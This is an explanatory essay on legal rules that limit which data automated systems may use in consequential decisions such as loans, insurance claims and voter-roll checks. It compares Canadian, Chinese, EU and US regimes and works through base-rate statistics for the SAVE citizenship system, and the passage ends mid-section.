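# Certified-source requirements for data used in consequential AI decisions

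## What a certified-source requirement is

A certified-source requirement is a legal rule that limits the data automated systems may use in a class of consequential decisions. These are decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as whether she gets a loan, whether an insurer pays her medical claim, or whether she stays on the voter roll. A system that makes or prepares such a decision may rely only on lawfully gathered data from a current source that a public authority has approved. The approver is the authority that certifies sources and can withdraw certification. The deployer is the organisation that runs the system on real cases, such as a bank or an election office.

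The three conditions apply to different things, which makes the rule hard to draft. Approval applies to a source, such as a credit bureau or a state's register of deaths. Currency depends partly on the source and partly on the individual record. A rule can set a refresh interval, the longest time allowed between updates, and the keeper of a register can meet it every night while the register still holds somebody's address from 2019 because nobody reported the move. Lawful collection applies to the act of gathering data, so one database can hold both lawfully and unlawfully collected records. An approver can therefore settle the first condition with one decision about a source, but the other two need repeated checks.

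The conditions also serve different purposes. Requiring approval and up-to-date data is mostly about accuracy, but requiring lawful collection is not, since a stolen bank statement can be accurate.

### One loan application

Suppose Dana applies online for a $12,000 loan from a lender that has automated the decision from end to end.

Data first enter when Dana fills in the form with her name, date of birth, address, employer and salary. Dana is the source of these data, and no authority has approved her. Read literally, the rule excludes what applicants report about themselves. That can't be what anyone intends, so a workable version has to allow for it.

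Next the system sends her name, birth date and address to a credit bureau, a company that keeps files on how people borrow and repay, and gets back the file the bureau believes is hers. It checks the salary with a payroll-data firm. It also pulls six months of transactions from her bank account under a consent clause in the lender's terms of service. Lenders call these transactions alternative data because they are not part of the ordinary credit file.

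A language model then checks the employer. It searches the web, opens the company's site and a local news story about layoffs, and adds a short note to the case. It also opens the lender's written credit policy. Finally, a scoring model uses all of this to estimate Dana's chance of default at 8 percent. The lender's cutoff is 6 percent, so the system refuses her.

Each of the three conditions can fail here while the other two hold. The bureau is an approved source and gathered its file lawfully, but the file still shows a $3,000 debt that Dana paid off in the spring. The payroll figure is only a week old and was lawfully obtained, but the firm that supplied it is not on any approved list. The bank transactions arrived within seconds through an approved intermediary, but under a consent clause buried so deeply that a court might not count it as consent. An auditor who checked only one condition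 would pass two of these three pieces of data.

The European Union's AI Act treats systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness as high-risk. *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's European federation, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on stand-alone high-risk systems.

### Three kinds of data

Nearly everything the lender's system took in about Dana to decide her case is input data, including the form, the bureau file, her salary and her transactions. An error in input data hurts one person at a time, and someone can usually fix it by correcting the record.

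The scoring model was trained on data about the lender's past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Dana may not appear in that data at all. An error in training data can slightly shift the score of every later applicant, so it can't be detected from any single refusal, and correcting the old record has no effect on the model until somebody retrains it. For training data, "current" means that past borrowers still resemble present ones, and a lender can update its loan file every week without learning whether they do.

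The web pages and the credit policy are retrieved material, which an AI system looks up while it works on a case. The model found the layoffs story mid-case without anyone at the lender choosing it, and the same search tomorrow may turn up something else. An approver can list databases but not the open web, so a certified-source requirement that covers retrieved material in practice limits where the system can search. Some retrieved material, like the credit policy, isn't about Dana or any other applicant but can still decide her case.

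If a rule requires only that decisions rest on "approved data", it is unclear which of these it covers. A narrow reading covers only input data, not the data used to develop the model. A broad reading covers all three, which may leave a lender that bought its scoring model from a vendor with no way to show compliance.

### Telling deployers to use good data, or naming the data

Lawmakers who worry about bad data in automated decisions can require deployers to use good data but let them choose the sources (a quality duty), or require them to use sources that someone else has chosen (a source restriction). A certified-source requirement is a source restriction with two further conditions.

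A lender can meet a source restriction while breaching a quality duty, and vice versa. Suppose it takes Dana's file from an approved bureau, the file is wrong, and she loses the loan. The lender has complied with a bare source restriction but may well have breached a quality duty, which required it to make sure that the data were accurate. If it instead relies on the unlisted payroll firm, and both the salary and the decision are right, it satisfies the quality duty but breaches the source restriction.

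The two kinds of rule differ in who judges accuracy and when. Under a source restriction, the approver judges it beforehand, once for everybody, and an auditor starts with a nearly clerical check, comparing the sources in the decision log with those on the list. Under a quality duty, each deployer judges accuracy for itself, and the auditor has to examine the evidence and argue about what "accurate" means for this program and this population. The second job is harder and leaves more room for excuses, but it also catches errors that the clerical check would miss.

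Both can be soft or hard. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is at the soft end. It is explicitly non-binding and names no permitted sources. Under its principles, which cover credit, health care, voting and many other areas, people should be protected from "inappropriate or irrelevant data use", and designers should collect only the data strictly necessary for the context.

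### A quality duty at work: Canada's directive

Canada's federal government has had a binding duty on data quality since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the terms on which departments may automate decisions about people and businesses. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that makes administrative rules for the government, and the Secretariat is its staff. A named official, normally the assistant deputy minister who runs the program, is responsible for compliance.

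Two clauses deal with data. In the text as amended in April 2023, clause 6.3.3 requires that official to validate that the data collected for and used by the system are "relevant, accurate, up-to-date" and in line with the Privacy Act and the government's policy on digital services. Clause 6.3.4, on governance, requires the official to set up measures that keep the data traceable and protected, control access to them, and ensure that the department collects, uses, keeps and disposes of them lawfully.

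Of the three conditions, the directive fully includes only lawful collection. It requires data to be "up-to-date" but sets no refresh interval, so each department decides what that means for its own program. It does not require approval of sources, only of some systems. It sorts systems into four impact levels. A Level III system needs permission to operate from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system, the highest level, needs it from the Treasury Board. Neither has to approve a list of databases. A department may use any source that it can lawfully obtain and is prepared to vouch for.

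Two procedures partly check that vouching. The first is a scored questionnaire, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. It has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, and the answers determine the impact level. Data has the most weight of the six risk areas, with 55 of 169 points. A system with the maximum score on data and zero on everything else would score about 33 percent, which is Level II. Good mitigation would lower that score, but not enough to reach Level I. Under this scheme, a department that uses sensitive or doubtful data takes on heavier obligations but may keep using the data, whereas a source restriction would require it to stop.

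The second is peer review, which is mandatory from Level II upward. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* has departments give reviewers information on where the data came from and under what sharing agreements. Reviewers should also confirm that the department has verified its legal authority to collect the personal information. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live. This is a meaningful check, but the department picks the reviewers (the guide warns against conflicts of interest), and they look at one system at a time. If five departments use the same faulty register, each set of reviewers has to find the fault separately.

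According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency or national security systems, although the guide encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they can for those systems. It also does not cover private companies, so Dana's lender would have no obligations under it. Within the departments it covers, the directive applies even to a system that only assembles information from several sources, for instance by data matching, and shows it to an officer who then decides. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the directive's definition may also include an AI agent that delegates tasks or makes transactions.

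The directive excludes systems that merely apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because they don't replace anyone's judgment. But an age check is only as accurate as the birth date it uses. Because the rules in these systems are simple, most of their errors will be data errors, yet the directive's data clauses don't apply to them. Departments still have to follow the general privacy and security rules.

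A department that breaks the directive faces whatever measures under the Financial Administration Act the Treasury Board thinks appropriate. The people affected can challenge the decision itself through any existing channels.

The government has revised the directive several times. The 2023 amendments extended it to internal services and, as *Law at the Speed of AI* notes, required departments to publish the impact assessment and the peer-review findings before launch. They also gave existing systems until April 2024 to meet the governance clause, 6.3.4, but no extra time to meet clause 6.3.3, which suggests that the governance clause was newer.

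A fourth review took up the distinction between training data and input data. The 2023 wording covers data "collected for, and used by" a system, which leaves unclear whether it includes the records used to build the model. The draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which went out for consultation that November, refers to both training data and input data. It has no separate term for retrieved material, though a page that the system looks up mid-case would presumably count as input. The draft would also require departments to publish, even for the lowest-impact systems, an explanation that includes the input data, their source and how the department collected them.

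The amended directive dates from June 2025. *SCITUS* (Etemad, 2026), a compliance framework for Canadian organisations, reports that systems older than 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply, so the transition is over. The amendment renumbered the section on quality. Peer review, for example, moved from 6.3.5 to 6.3.7, and citations of 6.3.3 or 6.3.4 should say that these are the 2023 numbers.

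### Partial versions, and the dispute over the full one

Few laws impose all three conditions, and most regimes impose only one or two. Canada's directive requires data to be current and lawfully collected, but not to come from approved sources. Quebec's privacy statute, Law 25, covers private companies but on this point requires only accuracy. As Etemad explains, a company must take reasonable steps to keep the personal information in its automated decisions correct and current, and the duty applies to the records, not the model's performance. China instead restricts the source, barring financial institutions from buying credit-reporting services from unlicensed firms. American election officials who check voters' citizenship through SAVE, a federal verification system, are using an official source, but its official status doesn't establish how often it is right. The full requirement is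 best understood as a design that someone could assemble from rules already in use.

People who favour restricting sources expect fewer errors, because someone has tested each source before any decision depends on it. They also expect to know who is responsible for the errors that remain. If the decision to refuse Dana rests on an approved bureau's file, the bureau can correct the file and the approver can explain why the bureau was on the list. If the decision rests on data from a dozen brokers, she may never find out which of them was wrong.

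Opponents argue that the requirement creates a single point of failure. When every lender must use the same few sources, an outage stops all of them, and a mistake about Dana follows her from one lender to the next. Whoever approves the sources also gains power over which firms can sell data and, in decisions about benefits or votes, which facts about a person count. And some good evidence will never come from an approved source. If Dana has paid her rent on time for nine years but no approved source records rent, the system has to decide as though she hadn't.

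## Deciding which decisions the rule covers and how strict it is

Whether the lender can count Dana's nine years of rent payments depends on how the rule is drafted. A looser rule that only bans certain bad sources would let the lender count them. So before choosing particular sources, the drafter has to choose a form of restriction and say which decisions and data it covers.

### Forms of restriction, from strict to loose

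Licensing is the strictest form in wide use. The lender may buy data about applicants only from licensed suppliers. This makes supervision feasible, because a central bank can closely watch three bureaus but probably not a thousand data brokers. It also gives an applicant somebody definite to complain to. But the licence applies to the firm rather than to its data, so a licensed bureau can sell phone records and shopping histories along with loan repayments unless the regulator adds rules on content.

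A closed list instead names the permitted records, such as payslips, tax returns and bureau files, and excludes everything else. American employers use one to check a new hire's right to work. The government's Form I-9 lists the acceptable documents, and the employer may not demand others. A closed list can restrict content more than licensing does but origin less, since any employer can issue a payslip. People know in advance what will count, and irrelevant data is kept out. The drawback is that nobody may use a helpful new kind of record until somebody amends the list.

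A list of banned sources reverses the default by allowing any source it omits. It needs no approver, costs little to run, and allows evidence about people without credit files. But it blocks only the sources its drafter thought of, and a banned source can return under another name or as an input to someone else's score.

The loosest form is a required minimum, under which the deployer must consult certain records and may add any other lawful evidence. This prevents the serious and common mistake of deciding a person's case from a proxy without looking at her own record, but it does nothing to keep out bad data.

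The right choice depends on where the errors come from. Licensing suits a market full of untraceable sellers. It is a poor remedy when an insurer holds the patient's whole chart and doesn't read it, and a required minimum does more good in that case. Statutes usually mix these forms, though not always deliberately.

### Licensing in full: China's measures of 2021

Caixin's *In Depth* (2021) reported that more than 1,000 Chinese companies were in the credit reporting business, many of them without proper supervision. They dealt in alternative data such as social network activity, text messages and e-commerce records. 张 and 朱 (2023) write in *替代数据在征信业中的应用与国际经验*, a Tsinghua University paper, that alternative data has helped extend loans to customers outside the traditional credit system but has also increased risks to personal information.

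The remedy was the People's Bank of China's *Measures for the Administration of Credit Reporting Services* (2021), in force since 1 January 2022. A firm needs a licence from the central bank to provide credit reporting on individuals. Article 5 bars financial institutions from buying credit services from any firm that is not legally qualified to supply them. This duty falls on the deployer, which is easier to find than its suppliers, and it extends to small lenders under local supervision.

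Credit information includes the analyses and evaluations that firms derive from raw data, so the rule still covers a broker that sells a score instead of the records behind it. Under Article 50, a firm that provides credit reporting in substance falls under the rule whether it calls the product "credit scoring" or "credit repair".

The People's Bank of China's *PBC Officials Answer Press Questions* exempts public bodies that give lenders information directly as part of their duties. It also exempts car dealers and estate agents who collect a customer's details for a lender without profiting from analysing them. The rule would allow Dana's own application form, because she isn't a firm selling credit services.

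The measures don't shut out the internet platforms that hold most of the alternative data. Caixin's 2021 report describes two lawful routes for passing data to lenders. A platform can become a shareholder of a licensed bureau and transfer its data there, or it can have a licensed bureau process the data. FintecDaily's *数据公司百融竟把持牌个人征信机构百行征信告了* (2026), an article on a Chinese trade site, sets out how the second route usually runs:

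1. The platform sends the applicant's identity details, the loan amount and the term to the bureau.
2. The bureau relays them to the lender.
3. The lender draws data from the bureau for its own risk check.
4. The lender's answer goes back through the bureau to the platform.

So the bureau is the source of some of its data and only passes on the rest. This matters to drafters elsewhere because a licensed bureau can pass on data of very mixed quality. The measures address this through rules on collection. A bureau must collect no more than it needs, may not gather data by deception or through illegitimate channels, and must check the source and quality of what it buys. It needs the person's consent, except for information that the law makes public, and must tell her the purpose. The lender also needs her consent when it queries the file. The bureau must report its data items, sources and partner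 firms to the central bank. This lets the approver see the sources behind the licence, though the text doesn't say that each source needs approval.

Under a retention rule, the bureau keeps a negative entry for five years from the day the problem ends, then removes it from its services.

The measures cover two of the three conditions in a certified-source requirement, approval and lawful collection, in some detail. They are much weaker on the third, that data be current. Bureaus must take steps to keep their data accurate, correct errors promptly and cross-check what different providers send them, but the measures set no refresh interval. A bureau that received Dana's repayment in spring and posted it in autumn would not have missed any stated deadline.

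The penalties are very small. A financial institution that breaches Article 5 has to correct the breach and faces a fine of at most 30,000 yuan (about $4,500). The manager directly responsible faces a fine of at most 1,000 yuan (about $150). Yicai Global's *China's Central Bank Fines Four Lenders for Anti-Money Laundering, Data Security Breaches* (2026) reports that the same central bank fined one major bank more than 17 million yuan in September 2026 under other rules, over 500 times the Article 5 maximum.

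The fines for breaking Article 5 are smaller than the profits lenders can make by breaking it, so two other pressures probably matter more. Unlicensed suppliers face much heavier penalties than their customers. In December 2020, before the measures existed, the central bank took nearly 20 million yuan in fines and confiscated gains from Pengyuan Credit Service for checking personal credit without a licence, as Caixin reported. Banks also have reason to obey an order to stop, because they need their supervisor's goodwill for everything else they do. A country whose lenders depend less on one regulator shouldn't expect the same rule and fines to produce the same result.

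Firms that were already doing credit reporting without a licence got 18 months to comply, until the end of June 2023. 汉坤 (2022), a review by the law firm Han Kun, notes that the banking regulator moved its own deadline on internet lending to 30 June 2023, partly to fit the credit reporting rules. By February 2023, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2023), platforms and data dealers were rushing to supply their data to just two licensed companies, Baihang and Pudao.

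### What licensing did to the Chinese market

财新网's *个人征信领域第一案 百融起诉百行与睿智有何隐情* (2026), a report from Caixin's Chinese site, says that the credit bureaus Baihang and Pudao both made their first profit in 2023, after the platforms had to cut their direct links to lenders. China now has three licensed personal credit bureaus, and FintecDaily puts Baihang's traffic at over 150 million queries a day, roughly one for every ten people in the country. These figures show that data now move through the licensed channel, but not whether lending decisions improved, since a query counts the same whether the returned file is right or wrong.

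The data firms did worse. Bairong, a listed company that supplies risk data to lenders, never obtained a personal licence. It has sued Baihang and another Baihang partner for infringing trade secrets. FintecDaily's account, which is partly guesswork about Bairong's motives, is that the bureau in the middle sees both who applies for a loan and who repays it, so it can build its own scores and no longer needs the firms that used to supply them. Bairong also lost 322 million yuan in the first half of 2026, after a profit of 201 million a year earlier. The company attributes the fall largely to separate rules on online loan facilitation, which began in October 2025 and lowered the price of such loans, so the loss is poor evidence against Article 5.

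财新网's *从“征信第一案”看数据要素市场演进* (2026), an opinion piece about the lawsuit, accepts that the reform set a baseline for the lawful flow of personal data, but argues that firms still fight over who controls the channel when the harder job is to get more data flowing reliably. That seems right, and predictable, because if every lender has to buy through a few gateways, firms will compete to control them.

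A licence also doesn't guarantee good service. In August 2023 the central bank fined Baihang 515,000 yuan for breaking rules, including those on handling credit information, and fined two staff members responsible for disputed records. 每经网's *央行：严格落实征信机构持牌经营要求 严厉打击无证经营非法征信活动* (2026) reports a speech on 13 November 2026 in which Zou Lan, a deputy governor of the central bank, promised strict enforcement of licensing and a crackdown on unlicensed credit reporting. This suggests that unlicensed business continues more than three years after the transition ended.

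Scope also mattered, because China requires only a filing with the authorities for agencies that handle credit data on companies. Caixin's *China Moves to Overhaul Corporate Credit Reporting With Clearer Exit Path* (2026) reports more than 150 corporate agencies, compared with the three for individuals. If the drafters had put both kinds of decision under the stricter rules, a small business's loan application would depend on as few agencies as Dana's.

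### Europe's consumer credit rule: free choice, with exclusions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the second Consumer Credit Directive, addresses the same problem without licensing anyone. Article 18 requires a lender, before lending, to assess whether the consumer can repay. The lender must use relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and the information must be proportionate to the loan. It may come from internal or external sources, including the consumer, and the lender must verify it where appropriate.

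Besides meeting this quality duty, the information must not include the special categories of data in EU privacy law, such as health, religion and trade union membership. Social networks do not count as an external source. A lender may not base a decision on credit history alone, even in a country that requires lenders to consult a credit database.

Most of the data in Dana's case would still be allowed. Her form is clearly allowed, and the payroll firm needs no approval. The lender can use the bureau file as long as it also considers something else. Six months of bank transactions can reveal payments to a clinic, a church and a union, so the lender would have to remove those before giving the data to the model. The layoffs story on a newspaper's website is arguably evidence about her economic circumstances, but Article 18 would rule out the same news if the model had found it in a former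 colleague's post on a social network. The adopted text, as published by the Council of the EU, doesn't include "social network" among its 22 definitions, so someone will have to decide whether a professional networking site or a forum for nurses counts.

Under the Chinese measures, a licensed bureau may supply unconventional data if it has consent and the data bear on the person's credit. The EU's Article 18, by contrast, does not require suppliers to hold a licence but prohibits some content whoever supplies it.

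Article 19 bars lenders from processing social network data contained in a credit database. It also requires database providers to have processes that keep their information accurate and up to date, again without setting a fixed interval.

Member states may waive the directive's creditworthiness duty for some non-profit lenders that serve only their own members and for some agreements that reschedule a loan already in trouble. They may also exempt certain interest-free debit cards from the whole directive. However, the new rules cover many "buy now, pay later" offers. Just before the change, Austria's retail association, Handelsverband, welcomed the protection against over-indebtedness but warned of high administrative costs and less freedom in how people pay (*EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie*, 2026).

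The new rules apply from 20 November 2026, but a directive binds governments, and a private lender generally owes its customers only what national law says. States had until November 2025 to write the rules into their own law. Austria did so through its Consumer Credit Act 2026. Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros* (2026) reported on 1 October that the European Commission had given Portugal and 15 other countries two months to finish. Spain was also late, and Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that the new protections weren't yet in force there. Anyone auditing a lender in December 2026 therefore has to start with the national statute, because the ban on using social network data may apply to a lender in Vienna before it applies to one in Madrid.

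### Health insurers: the patient's own record

Suppose Dana's mother breaks a hip and goes to a rehabilitation clinic. Her insurer's software compares her with thousands of earlier patients, predicts a stay of 16 days and recommends that payment stop on day 17. The data may be accurate, recent and lawfully obtained, but they describe other patients. She also has a heart condition, and her doctor has written that she can't yet climb stairs.

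California's SB 1120, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The tool must base its determination on the patient's medical history, individual circumstances as presented by the treating provider, and other relevant information in the clinical record. It may not rely solely on a group dataset. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must consider the same individual information.

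The better reading of this list of three kinds of record is that the patient's own record is a required minimum, which comparisons with other patients may supplement. If the list were closed, it would already exclude group datasets, and the statute would not need to forbid relying *solely* on them. The statute sets no numerical limit on supplementing, so an insurer's compliance officer could reasonably ask how much is too much.

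No one approves sources here, either. Insurers can fairly point out that the treating provider, who is the main source, has an interest in getting the treatment paid for. But the physician who reviews the case can question specific points in the provider's account, which she can't do with a prediction from other patients' data.

Other states have adopted these elements separately. Maryland's HB 820 of 2025 closely follows California on what the tool must consider, and requires insurers to review its performance at least quarterly. Texas's SB 815, from the same year, bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review a case before the insurer denies it for lack of medical necessity. Only the Maryland law is really a data rule. Under the Texas law, for example,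 a human reviewer could still deny care based on a table of averages.

Federal guidance covers some cases that SB 1120 does not. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare told private Medicare Advantage plans that they would break its rules if they let an algorithm decide coverage from a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history and her physician's recommendations. State insurance laws such as SB 1120 also generally can't regulate employers that fund their workers' health coverage themselves. Most Americans with coverage through a job are in such plans, so the strictness of SB 1120 matters little to them.

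These laws mostly guard against refusals and still let software approve care on its own. That's sensible in health insurance, where a wrong approval costs the insurer some money but a wrong denial can keep a patient from recovering. It works less well for credit. The EU directive has lenders assess borrowers partly for the borrowers' own protection, because bad data can also harm a person by getting her a loan she can't repay. A drafter who copies the health model into lending would leave that harm uncovered.

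### When the score is the decision

Most organisations will say that their software only produces a score and that a person makes the decision. If the rule covers only "automated decisions", that claim may be enough to put the whole system outside it.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with the argument in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, in December 2023. A lender refused a loan to a person the judgment calls OQ after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the assessment. SCHUFA disclosed the score and an outline of its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

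The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when these have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court held that calculating the score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. Its most persuasive reason was that, on SCHUFA's view, only the lender would owe OQ an explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA could give one but wouldn't have to.

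The stakes are at least as high for a certified-source requirement. If the rule bound Dana's lender only when it "decides", the lender could buy a score that another firm had calculated from any data, certified or not, and have an officer click "refuse". Under the Court's approach, the score is itself a decision, so the data restriction would also apply to the firm that calculated it.

The test is hard to apply, though, because whether the score is a decision depends on what somebody else does with it. SCHUFA sells the same score to a bank that always follows it and to one that treats it as one factor among many, and it may not know how each bank uses it. The Court relied on the German judges' finding that a low score led to refusal in almost every case, but it set no minimum percentage.

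An auditor can still check whether the officers or the score made the decisions. Suppose the lender's officers reviewed 1,000 applications that the system marked for refusal. If they reversed only 4, the score decided, even though the officers signed every letter. If they reversed 300, the lender can argue that its officers decided. Lenders can easily manipulate reversal rates, so the auditor should also ask what information the officers had apart from the score and how long they spent on each application. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and described the process as a way to speed up payment for routine tests. If reviews are that brief, a rule that exempts any decision a doctor has signed would exempt practically all of them.

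A simpler alternative is to cover any system whose output is an input to the decision. Canada's directive does roughly this, and it covers even software that only gathers the file for an officer. This removes the argument about who really decided, but it also puts a lot of harmless office software under the rule. The EU AI Act takes a middle course. A system in one of its high-risk areas can be exempt from the high-risk duties if it only does preparatory work and doesn't materially influence the outcome, but a system that profiles individuals, such as one that produces credit scores, can't be exempt.

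### Whether the rule reaches training data

The AI Act also addresses training data more clearly than any other law so far, by assigning a separate duty to each of two parties.

Article 10 binds the provider, the company that develops the system. Its training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The provider must also document where the data came from and, for personal data, why they were originally collected, and must examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Under Article 26(4), the deployer must make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, but only to the extent that it controls those data.

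Neither article restricts sources, and Article 26(4) doesn't mention whether input data must be accurate or up to date. The paid-off $3,000 debt in Dana's file is relevant, and it's hard to say what "representative" would mean for one applicant's file. Her protection against the stale entry comes from the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. There is also a gap when a vendor gathers the input data itself and gives the lender a finished score. The lender can say it didn't control the data, while the vendor's duties under Article 10 concern the data used to build and test the model.

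Both duties take effect in December 2027, along with the Act's other rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months later than the Act originally provided. They generally apply to a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, which gives lenders a reason to leave old models unchanged. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, a much stronger deterrent than 30,000 yuan.

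A certified-source requirement could also require training data to come from approved sources. The case for this is that errors in training data affect every applicant and don't appear in anyone's own file. The case against is mostly practical. The lender's best training data are its own past loans, which no approver has certified, and many of the people in those records can no longer be asked for consent. A strict reading would also rule out any general-purpose language model, because such models are trained on more text than anyone could certify.

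Under China's measures, when a negative entry reaches its five-year limit, the bureau must stop using it in its services but may keep it as sample data if it anonymises it. The old default can still help train a model, but it can no longer count against the person who defaulted. The same division would work for a certified-source requirement. The rules on approved sources, refresh intervals and consent would apply strictly to data about the person whose case is being decided. Training data would need documented origin, lawful collection and a test of whether past borrowers still resemble present ones. Dana's lender could then use a model built on its own loan book, but would have to show that the borrowers in that book are similar enough to her.

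## Testing whether a source is accurate enough to approve

An approver can certify a source as accurate only for a particular purpose, because a database that is reliable for one question may be unreliable for another. The US Social Security Administration's records are good evidence that a number belongs to a particular name and birth date, but much weaker evidence of whether that person is a citizen today. The test therefore has to start from a written purpose that specifies who will be checked, what the source will be used to determine about them, and what happens to anyone who fails.

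The wording of a question matters because a source can answer one question well and a seemingly identical one poorly. For example, a database with gaps can show fairly well which people on a voter roll are citizens, since one passport record is enough to establish citizenship. It can still be a poor guide to which people on the roll are not citizens, because that answer often rests on not finding a record.

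### Drawing the samples

One way to test a source is to look up randomly chosen people and compare its answers with better evidence. This works badly when the thing you are looking for is rare. If a check flags 300 people in a million, a random sample of 5,000 will contain only one or two of them on average, too few to show how often the flags are wrong.

The tester should therefore sample flagged and unflagged people separately. A random sample of about 385 flagged people is enough to estimate the share of correct flags to within 5 percentage points. A county with fewer flagged people can check them all.

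The unflagged group is harder to test. If the check misses 10 ineligible voters in a million, a sample of 10,000 unflagged voters would include one of them about one time in ten. It takes less work to run the check on people whose status the tester already knows. Testing noncitizens with current green cards shows how often the check misses someone, and testing citizens from recent naturalisation ceremonies shows how often it wrongly flags the people it is most likely to get wrong.

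A test with no wrong flags only puts an upper limit on the true rate of wrong flags. If a check flags none of *n* known citizens, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To claim a rate below 0.01 percent with that confidence, she needs to test about 30,000 known citizens without a wrong flag.

The evidence used to check a source has to be independent of the source and closer to the fact. For citizenship that means a passport, a naturalisation certificate or a birth certificate. For a debt it means the creditor's ledger and the borrower's receipts. A second database that copied its entries from the first will contain the same mistakes. The person who judges the evidence shouldn't know what the source returned, since knowing may lead her to give the source the benefit of the doubt.

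Some cases will stay open because people move, ignore letters or can't find a document. The tester should report these separately from correct flags and errors, because counting them as correct makes the source look more accurate than it is, and counting them as errors makes it look less accurate.

### The base-rate calculation

A hypothetical state has 1,000,000 registered voters, 200 of whom are ineligible because they aren't citizens. A check that catches 95 percent of the ineligible voters flags 190 and misses 10. It also flags some of the 999,800 eligible voters by mistake. These are false positives, and their share of all eligible voters is the false-positive rate. The table shows the results at three false-positive rates.

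| False-positive rate | Eligible voters flagged | Ineligible voters flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 190 | 66% | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 190 | 16% | 99.90% |
| 1% | 9,998 | 190 | 2% | 99.00% |

The fourth column is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people whom the check flagged correctly. If *p* is the share of people who are ineligible, *s* the share of those whom the check catches, and *f* the false-positive rate, then

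positive predictive value = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the second term in the denominator can easily be much larger than the first. In this state, most of the check's flags are right only if it wrongly flags fewer than about one in 5,300 eligible voters.

Overall accuracy doesn't reflect any of this. A program that flagged nobody would be wrong about only the 200 ineligible voters, so it would be 99.98 percent accurate, which is higher than the accuracy of the check in the middle row.

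The same check can work well elsewhere. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 500 of them don't qualify. The check flags 475 of the 500 and, with a 1 percent false-positive rate, 95 qualified people. That makes 83 percent of its flags right, compared with 2 percent on the voter roll. An approver who certifies the check for election offices based on its record with benefits hasn't tested whether it is accurate enough for voter rolls.

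The assumed rate of 200 per million is, if anything, too high. Friedman and Orey (2026) report in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* that an audit in Utah found 27 noncitizens and 25 likely noncitizens among more than 2 million voter records, or about 26 per million. Declare's state-by-state *Non-citizen Voter Roll Investigation* reports that Alabama announced 186 among roughly 3.7 million voters, or about 50 per million. At Utah's rate, even the check in the top row would be right about only one flagged person in five.

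### How SAVE works

American election offices run this kind of check on real voter rolls through SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), operates SAVE. Friedman and Orey date the system to 1987, when its purpose was to help benefit agencies check the status of immigrant applicants.

For that job it didn't need much data on native-born Americans. Until 2025 an office had to pay a fee and enter people one at a time, each with an identifying number issued by DHS. Election offices rarely have those numbers, and native-born citizens don't have one.

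In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. A joint investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, published in February 2026, found that the agency had 30 days to remake the system. A USCIS official said on a recorded call that his team had "tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks". In May 2025 USCIS (2025) announced that users could search by Social Security number and submit many cases at once. The agency also dropped the fees, allowed searches on the last four digits and later added passport data from the State Department.

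The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, a brief to the Supreme Court, sets out the sequence of checks:

1. The election office uploads a spreadsheet with each person's name, date of birth, full or partial Social Security number (or a DHS number) and the reason for the check.
2. SAVE searches Social Security records to see whether the details match, whether the person is a citizen and whether she has died.
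3. If the details match but don't confirm a living citizen, SAVE looks for a DHS number, either in the spreadsheet or in the Social Security record. If it finds one, it searches 16 more federal systems.
4. If those don't confirm citizenship either, a USCIS analyst reviews the case by hand, going to paper files where necessary.
5. SAVE either reports that the person is a citizen or prompts the office to contact her for proof.

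The department said the system handled more than a million requests a day. The Washington Times (2026) reported over 60 million voter queries since April 2025. Friedman and Orey counted 101 election offices in 29 states with agreements to use it. A federal court blocked the overhauled version in June 2026, and the Supreme Court let it resume on 25 September (NPR, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026).

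### Why the records miss new citizens

The Social Security Administration records a person's citizenship when they apply for a number. Immigrants often get their numbers when they start work, years before they naturalise, and nothing guarantees that the record is updated afterwards. In 2006 the agency's inspector general estimated that about 3.3 million of the people listed as noncitizens, or about 7 percent, had since become citizens.

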